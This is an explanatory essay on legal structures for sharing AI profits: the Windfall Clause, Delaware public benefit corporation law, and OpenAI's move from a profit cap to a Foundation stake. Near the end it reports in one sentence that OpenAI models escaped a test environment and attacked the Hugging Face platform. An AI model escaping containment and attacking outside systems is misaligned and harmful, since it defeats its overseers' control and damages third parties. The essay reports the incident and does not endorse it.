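# Public benefit corporations and capped-profit companies as legal means of sharing AI profits

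## The Windfall Clause and its reliance on the business judgment rule

Public benefit corporations and capped-profit companies both build a claim for the public into a business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter (the founding document that states its purpose and the rights of its shares) names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside profit. A capped-profit company limits investors' returns to an agreed multiple of their investment, and the rest goes to a nonprofit. Leading artificial intelligence developers have used both forms. OpenAI adopted the capped-profit form in 2019, and Anthropic is a PBC.

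A company can also promise to share its profits without changing its structure. The Windfall Clause is the most fully worked-out promise of this kind, and it makes a useful baseline because a special company form is only worth the trouble if it does better than a promise. The value of any such arrangement depends on whether directors may give away money that would otherwise go to stockholders, and whether anyone can make them do so once the money exists.

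### How much a signatory would owe

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit to donating a set part of any extremely large future profits. The report expands a short paper of the same title by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019). A formula called the Windfall Function sets how much a company owes. It expresses the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy, and applies a higher rate to each successive bracket, much as an income tax does.

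"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product (GWP) is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). One tenth of one percent of GWP is then $268 billion, and one percent is $2.68 trillion, so the profit divides into $268 billion below the first threshold, $2.412 trillion between the two, and $2.32 trillion above the second.

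| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on that slice | Slice in the example | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company of 2018, earned about $111 billion, or 0.13% of gross world product, and would have owed roughly $250 million under the proposed brackets. Apple, the second most profitable, would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket. They offer the brackets as a sketch and list several variants, including a cap on investors' returns like OpenAI's.

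### What directors may give away

The legal argument is mostly about Delaware, where more large American companies incorporate than in any other state. Directors of a Delaware company owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Judges seldom ask whether a decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they defer to directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and acted in good faith. The usual justification is that directors who feared being second-guessed would avoid risks that stockholders want them to take.

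Section 122(9) of Delaware's corporation statute gives every company the power to donate for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes. Directors must still use that power in the company's interest, and the business judgment rule covers gifts as it covers other spending. But a manager who also works for the recipient charity, for example, would probably lose the rule's protection, because the gift would no longer be disinterested.

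Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they look to the federal tax code, which caps a corporation's charitable deduction at 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case on the percentage, Sullivan v. Hammer (1990), which concerned Occidental Petroleum's plan to pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, approved a settlement that included the gift. It held that the gift was within the range of reasonableness without deciding which figure was right, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The precedent is favorable but weak, because a judge who approves a settlement decides that the compromise is fair given each side's chances, which is a lower standard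 than winning at trial.

The Windfall Function's payments are less extravagant as percentages of profit than their dollar totals suggest. The $488 billion payment is 9.8% of the company's profit, just inside the tax guide. Total payments pass 10% of profit only when profit exceeds about 1.9% of GWP, and they reach 18% at the top of the 20% bracket. So, at least for a company that only just earns a windfall, the reason for the gift is more likely to cause trouble than its size.

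Two decisions show the limits on directors' freedom to put other aims ahead of stockholder value. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist, who together controlled the company, had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority stockholder. They argued that they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service. Chancellor William Chandler struck the defence down. He reasoned that because they had chosen to run a for-profit corporation, they could not defend a policy that openly aimed at something other than the corporation's value to stockholders. However, the case concerned a takeover defence, which courts review more strictly than donations, and the court did not order Craigslist to charge for its free listings.

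In the more recent decision, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta stockholder James McRitchie argued that most of Meta's investors own shares across the whole market, so directors who serve them must avoid harming the wider economy. Laster (2024), a judge on the Court of Chancery, dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders only as investors in that company. Even the older Delaware case that upheld a charitable gift, *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), fits this view, since the directors rationally believed that the gift would make the firm more valuable.

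Directors may still look after employees, creditors or the public as long as stockholders gain something from it. Laster also stresses that directors should look to long-term value, which leaves room for benefits that are distant and hard to measure. This latitude disappears when the company is up for sale to the highest bidder. Even when directors have it, their reason for giving must be the benefit to stockholders. A board that announced it had signed the Windfall Clause purely for humanity's sake, with no business reason on record, would give a hostile stockholder most of what they needed to win a lawsuit.

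### Judging the promise on the day it is made

O'Keefe and colleagues offer goodwill among customers, easier recruitment, and less risk of punitive regulation or expropriation as business reasons. The evidence for these is uneven. They cite a study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang which found wages 38% lower at firms with strong reputations for social responsibility, but that is weak evidence that a promise concerning the 2060s would affect salaries. Directors, however, need only a rational belief, not proof, that the benefit is worth the cost, and that belief is easier to hold if the cost is small.

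The defence of the clause therefore rests mainly on valuing the promise when the company signs it, not when the payment comes due. *The Windfall Clause* compares the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum looks absurd as pay at a company of that size, but the grant was normal because the options' value in 2005 was small and uncertain.

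The analogy fits the timing of the commitment better than its purpose. A stock option gives the person who runs the company a direct reason to raise its value. The recipients of a promised donation don't run the company, so the company's return has to come from the goodwill and political safety described above.

To estimate the cost, the authors suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount at 10% a year, because money due far in the future is worth less today, and arrive at an expected cost of $649 million. This is too low. Their formula multiplies each year's payment by 0.9, which amounts to a discount rate of about 11%. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1, and over four decades the difference adds up. With payments starting in 2061, the calculation is:

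0.01 × ($488.12 billion ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.1^41 ≈ $0.98 billion

If the first payment falls in 2060 itself, the result is $1.08 billion. This correction changes the paper's comparison with Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars. The paper puts the cost of the Clause about 60% above Gilead's donations, but the corrected figure is more than double them. The argument still holds, because a large technology company could defend spending on this scale.

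The assumptions about probability and timing matter far more. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company has a 30% chance of the same windfall ten years from now, with payments starting the year after:

0.30 × ($488.12 billion ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.1^10 ≈ $565 billion

That cost is nearly 600 times the earlier figure, because the higher probability multiplies it by 30 and the 31 fewer years of discounting multiply it by another 19. Directors could no longer call the promise cheap. They would have to point to benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars today, which better recruitment alone will not provide.

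Even then, the Clause would cost 9.8% of the expected windfall profit however likely the windfall became, so a court that cared mainly about proportion might not object. Political risk also grows with the windfall. "The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" suggests that a company earning such sums might face taxes or expropriation costing more than the Clause, in which case signing could still be a good bargain. But nobody knows whether signing would protect the company from a legislature, and that possibility seems a weak basis for so large a promise.

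O'Keefe and colleagues treat the project as urgent because a company with a clear prospect of windfall profits would find the Clause more costly and be less likely to sign. They also allow that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. They note in another context that, if directors respect their duties, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. The companies most likely to earn a windfall are therefore the hardest to sign up, unless they commit early.

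### Who could make the company pay

The business judgment rule protects a board whether it signs the Clause or declines to, so the rule permits signing but doesn't require it. *The Windfall Clause* relies on contract law to bind the company later.

*The Windfall Clause* proposes that the company sign with a "distributor", a body that will receive the money and spend it for the public. If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's giving, the Clause is an ordinary contract and the distributor can sue on it. If the distributor promises nothing, the paper relies on promissory estoppel, the doctrine by which courts enforce some one-sided promises because other people have relied on them. It cites the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a promise to a charity as binding even without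 proof of reliance, though courts in California and New York still require some. The paper predicts that creating a distributor, or persuading rival companies to sign, would count as reliance, and that the small payments due in the 1% bracket would help show that the company meant to be bound.

This is a reasonable case, but under the same *Restatement* rule, a court may limit the remedy for a broken promise "as justice requires". A university that has planned around a $100,000 pledge will probably get its money, but it is much less certain that a judge would order the full $488 billion a year based on reliance alone. A signatory that intends to be bound should therefore make a proper exchange of promises.

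A stockholder might also try to block the payments once they fall due. The Windfall Clause report gives two answers. First, Delaware courts generally apply a three-year limit to claims for breach of fiduciary duty, counted from the wrongful act, and in Kahn v. Seaboard the Court of Chancery held that continuing to perform a contract does not restart that period. A suit in 2060 over a promise signed in 2025 would therefore come decades too late. Second, judges are reluctant to cancel an innocent third party's contractual rights, even when directors did wrong in granting them.

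The second answer has a known exception. Laster recounts that in the Revlon takeover case of 1986, the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by favouring one bidder, and the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let that bidder enforce the protections it had won. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the court did not regard the bidder as innocent. That distinction is fair, but it means a distributor should be independent of the company and should not sign when those involved know that a windfall is close.

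Both answers only keep stockholders from stopping a payment, and neither makes a reluctant company pay. Only the distributor could do that, because members of the public have no contract to sue on. A weak or friendly distributor could agree to soften the terms, and directors' duty to stockholders would give them good reason to ask as the windfall approached. *The Windfall Clause* recognises that a signatory in this position would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It suggests that the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and even share any AI system that would give the company an advantage in court.

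### Four strengths of commitment

A contract is therefore one of several ways a company can commit to sharing profits, and a public statement is among the weakest. Before its stock market listing in 2004, Google announced that it intended to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form, and it did so the next year. A would-be recipient has very little basis for suing over a stated intention like that, and a later board can drop it.

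A contract gives one identified party the right to sue. It still binds the company if new directors take over or the current ones change their minds, but its strength depends on how independent that party is and what terms it negotiated.

A charter term changes what directors are supposed to pursue, so they no longer need to justify every gift by its return to stockholders. Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, explains that a purpose clause can orient directors' duties, and that directors may not abandon the stated purpose because they prefer another. Under the McRitchie opinion, investors who want directors to serve the whole economy can likewise write that into the charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) identifies this as a way to get by agreement what the court would not impose.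 The PBC is a ready-made version, with a duty to balance profit against a public benefit. However, a charter mainly governs directors and stockholders, who can usually vote together to amend it, and a general purpose does not commit the company to any particular sum.

Transferring shares now has an important advantage over promising to share profits later, because the recipient owns something immediately and does not have to wait for directors to keep a promise. The value of the holding grows with the company, and the directors owe the recipient the same duties they owe any other stockholder. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a version in which a nonprofit would receive stock or bonds that convert into stock after a windfall. Ownership still does not guarantee cash, since the board decides whether to pay dividends and can issue new shares that shrink the nonprofit's percentage. The transfer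 also costs existing stockholders immediately, whether or not a windfall ever comes. That cost may be small for a young company, but even a few percent of a company that investors already value in the hundreds of billions is a very large gift.

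## What Delaware's public benefit corporation statute changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter now has eight short sections, and ordinary corporate law governs everything they don't cover. A PBC has stockholders, can pay them dividends and can list its shares on an exchange. The statute mainly changes what directors must aim for.

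### A named benefit and a duty to balance

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Sharing AI profits with the world's poor would easily qualify. So would much vaguer aims, because the section doesn't set a minimum precision. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, advise companies to name a benefit that is narrower than a restatement of the statute but broad enough to last. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals as its benefit and leave out how it delivers them.

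Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. None ranks above the others. This removes the difficulty Craigslist's owners faced in *eBay v. Newmark*, because a PBC board that shares a windfall doesn't have to show that the gift will help recruitment or keep regulators friendly. It can give because the charter names giving as one of the company's purposes.

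The board still cannot ignore stockholders' returns altogether. Under Section 361, the general corporation law also applies wherever the PBC rules don't differ from it, so gifts probably still have to be reasonable in size. The tax code's 10% guide would be an odd measure for a company that exists partly to give money away, but the statute doesn't provide another.

The statute also sets no minimum for how much a company must donate. An AI developer whose charter names the responsible development of AI as its public benefit could argue that selling a useful and safe model provides that benefit, and donate nothing.

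### The protection for directors

Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo call this a statutory business judgment rule. Directors of a PBC therefore do not have to justify a gift by its benefit to stockholders, but their decision whether to give receives much the same deference as it would in an ordinary corporation. A board that gives away a fifth of the company's profits and one that gives nothing can both rely on section 365(b), as long as each looked into the question and had a rational reason.

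Section 365(c) adds to this protection. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with $20 billion of stock can therefore vote against a donation and usually still count as disinterested. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise. Bad faith and disloyalty are the main faults for which a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, so in most cases a plaintiff could ask only for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

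In the leading case on these provisions, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) ruled on a rescue financing at MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's debt agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise the money from new investors. Two of its lenders, the investment funds Tilden Park and King Street, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million of new financing. They also wanted the right to convert the nearly $109 million MPower owed them into stock at $2.04 a share, later raised to $2.25. The price in MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had been $15.50. Conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company and cut the other stockholders' share from 74.5% to 15%.

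MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and gave other investors nine days to make an offer. Stockholders with more than half of the shares objected and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote on 28 March 2025, and holders of nearly 30% of the common stock sued.

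When a deal hands over control of an ordinary company, the Revlon rule requires directors to seek the best price reasonably available. On 29 July 2026 Cook, a judge on the Court of Chancery, held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone would contradict the balancing requirement. Cook then dismissed the case under section 365(b). The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They challenged only the search for a better price, which concerns just one of the interests directors must balance. The deal also wasn't so lopsided that no sensible person would approve it, since MPower got cash it badly needed.

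The court in *Cook* did not decide whether courts should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its everyday decisions. Courts do this for ordinary companies under a test called enhanced scrutiny, examining whether the directors acted reasonably. The court suggested that a version for PBCs might examine whether the balance the directors struck was within a reasonable range. It also left open how much directors must learn to count as informed in such a sale, since these plaintiffs would have lost under either standard.

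Under the ruling, a board selling an AI company that is a PBC could choose a lower bidder who agreed to keep a commitment to share windfall profits over a higher bidder who refused. The board of an ordinary company could not make that choice under Revlon.

The MPower ruling is less encouraging about enforcement. The plaintiffs were investors who wanted a better deal for themselves, and nobody claimed that MPower had neglected its students. In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected this because it was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it, although they could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing. The committee never had to show that it had balanced anything. A stockholder who suspected a board of ignoring the public benefit would also need facts to support the claim, and a well-advised board can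 make that harder. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, recommend that directors record in their minutes that they considered each of the interests. This is sensible advice, but a board can follow it without giving up any money.

### Reports and lawsuits

Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the company's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and its own assessment of its success. The section does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. Many other states require more, including outside evaluations and annual public reports, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s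 Status* (2020).

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing requirement. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. For a PBC worth $500 billion, the thresholds are:

- Unlisted: 2% × $500 billion = $10 billion
- Listed: the lesser of $10 billion and $2 million = $2 million

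Going public lowers the threshold by a factor of 5,000. A moderately wealthy individual could then meet it, whereas before the listing only founders and the very largest investors could hope to.

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue on that ground. A charity could get around this by buying $2 million of stock in a listed PBC and suing as a stockholder. Delaware generally requires plaintiffs suing on a company's behalf to have owned stock when the wrong took place, so the charity would have to buy before then. Plaintiffs must also first ask the board to act, or explain why asking would be futile.

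Bringing such a case would generally go against other stockholders' financial interest. In the Windfall Clause's main example, an investor with 2% of the company who forced it to pay the $488 billion would give up a claim on about $9.8 billion a year, before tax. Some might sue anyway out of conviction, or because they own shares in many other companies that the money would help.

Even a willing plaintiff would have a hard case to prove. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo expect that a plaintiff would have to allege that directors had abandoned one of the interests, pursued it so feebly that they consciously disregarded it, or made a trade-off no rational person would make. A board that ran a modest grants programme would probably be safe. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed or plan to soon, but notes that case law on their directors' duties is scarce. No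 stockholder appears to have won a case by arguing that a Delaware PBC did too little for its stated benefit.

### Writing a windfall formula into the charter

A charter could give a court something more definite to enforce by including the Windfall Function. The company would name the sharing of windfall profits as its public benefit, and a separate clause would require it to pay a distributor whatever the formula yields each year. If the formula appeared only as part of the named benefit, directors would only have to balance it against other interests, including what stockholders wanted, and could settle on much less than the $488 billion.

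If the payment were compulsory, a judge would only have to compare what the company owed with what it paid. There is a good argument that neither the protection in section 365(b) nor the 2% threshold would apply, since both concern balancing and a fixed payment doesn't require any. A company that didn't want to pay would argue that the clause is invalid because it stops directors from balancing interests as the statute requires. No court seems to have ruled on a term like this, so relying on one carries some legal risk.

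The statute offers other ways to strengthen the commitment. Under section 365(c), a charter can provide that a failure to balance counts as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. Under section 366(c), it can require the company to report more often, publish its reports and obtain outside certification. A company with a windfall term could be required to publish its profit, the GWP estimate it used and the amount due each year. A company can also adopt a stricter rule than balancing for particular decisions. OpenAI, for example, requires its directors to consider only its mission on safety questions.

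The distributor would still want its own contract so that it could sue. A charter term would give the board a justification for signing it, even if a windfall were close, because the directors would be carrying out a purpose the stockholders had already agreed to.

But stockholders can also change their minds, because by default a board can propose deleting a charter term and holders of a majority of the voting stock can approve it. In the example, they would be voting on whether to keep $488 billion a year for themselves. The company's founders could make this harder by writing a higher threshold into the charter, such as 90%, or by giving the distributor a special share with the right to veto any change. The same protection should cover mergers and moves to another state, because either could replace the charter.

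### Leaving the form

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to stop being a PBC. *Senate Bill No. 47*, which created the form in 2013, made it difficult to become a PBC or to stop being one, and gave even holders of non-voting shares a vote. Stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC also had appraisal rights, which let them cash out at a fair value determined by the Court of Chancery. *Senate Bill 75* (2015) relaxed these rules, and *HB 341* (2020) removed most of what was left.

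| Law | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Appraisal rights on becoming a PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of every class, voting or not | Two-thirds of every class, voting or not | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of voting stock | Two-thirds of voting stock | Yes, but not for most listed or widely held stock |
| 2020 | Majority of voting stock | Majority of voting stock | None |

The amendments were attractive mainly because they made it easier for companies to become public benefit corporations. Under the 90% rule, a small minority could stop an established company from converting, and appraisal could make a successful vote expensive. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) predicted that the 2020 changes would open the form to public companies. But lawmakers also lowered the vote required to leave the form, which made a company's commitment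 worth less.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, with the aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, as The Decoder noted, and was stricter than Delaware in this respect. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays CNBC's reporting on state records. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that were public benefit corporations. The case suggests that a prominent company can drop the form without many people noticing, though it does not test Delaware's voting rules.

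### What the form is worth if nobody sues

Supporters of the PBC think it is valuable even without enforcement. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo call it an "enormous advantage" for a company that wants to do good while making a profit. This seems right for a board that already wants to share a windfall. Any sharing is most likely to come from such a board, and the PBC form removes the best legal argument against sharing.

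The form may also attract investors who accept its purpose. A PBC must state its status on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholder meeting, so investors know what kind of company it is. Faegre Drinker reports that Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has urged large institutional investors to support the model. A company whose stockholders accepted its purpose when they invested might find it awkward to abandon its stated benefit, and the statement it must give them every two years would at least provide figures to ask about.

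These expectations probably matter less when the sums are very large. Many people will buy stock in a leading AI company because they expect it to make a great deal of money, whatever public benefit its charter names. Later buyers will have paid a price that reflects those hopes, so they will have more to lose from a generous board than the founders' first backers did. And xAI's exit suggests that disappointing everyone else might not hurt the company's reputation much.

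## OpenAI's profit cap and the ownership stake that replaced it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership with a profit cap, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with an ordinary shareholding for the nonprofit.

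### How the cap worked

OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The Charter is a public statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors and employees.

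OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor. For the first round it was 100 times the money invested. Suppose an investor put in $10 million, so that the cap was $1 billion, and the stake turned out to be worth $5 billion:

- Investor: $1 billion
- Nonprofit: $5 billion − $1 billion = $4 billion

In an ordinary company, the investor would keep all $5 billion. The cap applies only once an investment has grown more than a hundredfold, so if the stake had been worth $800 million, the investor would have kept all of it even under the cap.

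OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples, and in 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple, apparently for new investments. A low multiple can still produce a large cap, since nine times a $10 billion investment is $90 billion. In 2023 The Information reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. If that applied to the investor above, nine increases would raise the $1 billion cap to about $5.2 billion, and the nonprofit would get nothing unless the stake had also grown.

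### Why the business judgment rule hardly mattered

Delaware law lets a partnership agreement expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties. The main limit is that the agreement can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from using gaps in the contract to cheat the other. Limited liability companies, the form OpenAI's business later took, have the same freedom.

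OpenAI used this freedom to put its mission first. Under its operating agreement, duties to the mission and the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from a former OpenAI employee, a law professor and two advocacy groups, quotes this provision.

OpenAI's investors had agreed in advance that returns above their caps belonged to the nonprofit. Paying the nonprofit those returns would have fulfilled that agreement rather than made a gift, so the board would not have needed a business reason or the protection of the business judgment rule. An investor who objected would have had to argue that OpenAI had misread the contract.

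The nonprofit had two means of making OpenAI pay, since it had a contractual right to profits above the cap and controlled the company that owed them. The two attorneys general could step in if the nonprofit's board neglected its charitable purpose. However, the board could also agree to change the deal. OpenAI never promised that the cap would be permanent. In 2019 it said that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", but that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

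### From cap to stake

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports put its proposed stake in the PBC at about $30 billion.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage because the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and its claim on future profits were charitable assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings started a review in October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and confirmed that it would remove the profit caps.

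The conversion closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

OpenAI said the capped structure made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, added in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives.

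Competition is a fairly weak argument for removing the caps. If rivals were going to keep OpenAI's profits modest, the caps would rarely have applied and investors would have lost little by keeping them. Investors had reason to want the caps removed mainly if they thought very large returns were still possible. A better, practical argument is that a company with a different cap for each investor is hard to value and even harder to list on a stock exchange.

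Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that giving up the caps and the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI itself would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. After the deal closed, its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. The statement said that outsiders could not judge the financial exchange without knowing the terms of the caps and the warrant. It also raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

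OpenAI could not simply drop the cap, as a company might drop a stated intention to donate, because the nonprofit owned the right to profits above the cap. Two public officials were also checking that the nonprofit got something fair in return for giving up that right.

### When the cap would have paid more

Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for all its owners, *C* the sum of all the investors' and employees' caps, and *s* the nonprofit's share of the stock. Ignoring the warrant, the nonprofit receives:

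- With the cap: *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*
- With the stake: *s* × *V*

The two are equal when *V* = *C* ÷ (1 − *s*). OpenAI has not published the sum of the caps, so this example uses an invented figure of $1 trillion. With a 26% stake, the break-even point is $1 trillion ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value | Nonprofit's money with the cap | Nonprofit's money with a 26% stake |
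|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The formula slightly understates what the nonprofit would have received under the cap. Some investors would have reached their limits before others, so the nonprofit would have started to collect earlier than the table shows.

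The warrant narrows the gap at very high valuations, though probably not by much. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise in the share price means a value of at least $5 trillion. At that point, the Foundation would need to own 80% of the company to match what the cap would have paid. If the caps were much higher, totaling $4 trillion, the stake would pay more than the capped structure until OpenAI was worth about $5.4 trillion.

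So the stake is already worth something and is better if OpenAI is merely very successful, though the cap was better for the extreme case that windfall proposals address. The stake still looks generous compared with the Windfall Clause. Ignoring tax, a 26% share of profits exceeds what the Windfall Function would collect until a company's yearly profit passes about 13% of gross world product. But the Clause requires cash every year, which a stake does not guarantee.

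### What the attorneys general can enforce

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which Bonta agreed not to object. Jennings secured similar commitments for Delaware.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% holding against a removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to approve it. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors.

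On safety and security, the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt the release of a model. These safeguards are much stronger than the balancing requirement that normally applies to a PBC, but they don't cover ordinary business decisions about money. If the PBC had $20 billion to spare, for example, its directors could weigh stockholders' interests against the mission and build new data centres instead of paying a dividend, of which the Foundation would receive about $5 billion.

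The memorandum sets no minimum dividend or donation. The closest it comes is a duty to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This duty could be valuable if access to advanced AI becomes worth more than cash, but the nonprofit benefits only if its board asks for these resources.

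The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change. The notice requirement does not cover the Foundation's ordinary shares, so a plan to sell or give away much of its 26% stake would not trigger it, although general charity law would still apply. This gap may come to matter because OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come out of the Foundation's holding.

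Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum's only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and neither can end it alone. Members of the public can't sue under it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity".

The Foundation could also sue as a stockholder, since it owns far more than the 2% needed to bring a claim over the balancing requirement. But nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of those voting on a suit would be its defendants. If these directors put the PBC's investors ahead of the Foundation, the attorneys general could challenge them for breaching their duties to it.

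### The first year

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review found that OpenAI had kept several of its commitments, including the Class N powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. The review rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California is investigating that incident. The review gave OpenAI the same rating on its duty to support the nonprofit, which had no chief executive and no known staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

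The attorneys general had also required a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that condition on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written for the deal's first anniversary, calls this the bare minimum.

The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after the October anniversary, but the PBC had not published one when the review was finished. The memorandum doesn't specify which figures the report must contain, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing the terms of the warrant or how much money has reached the public.

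### *Musk v. Altman*

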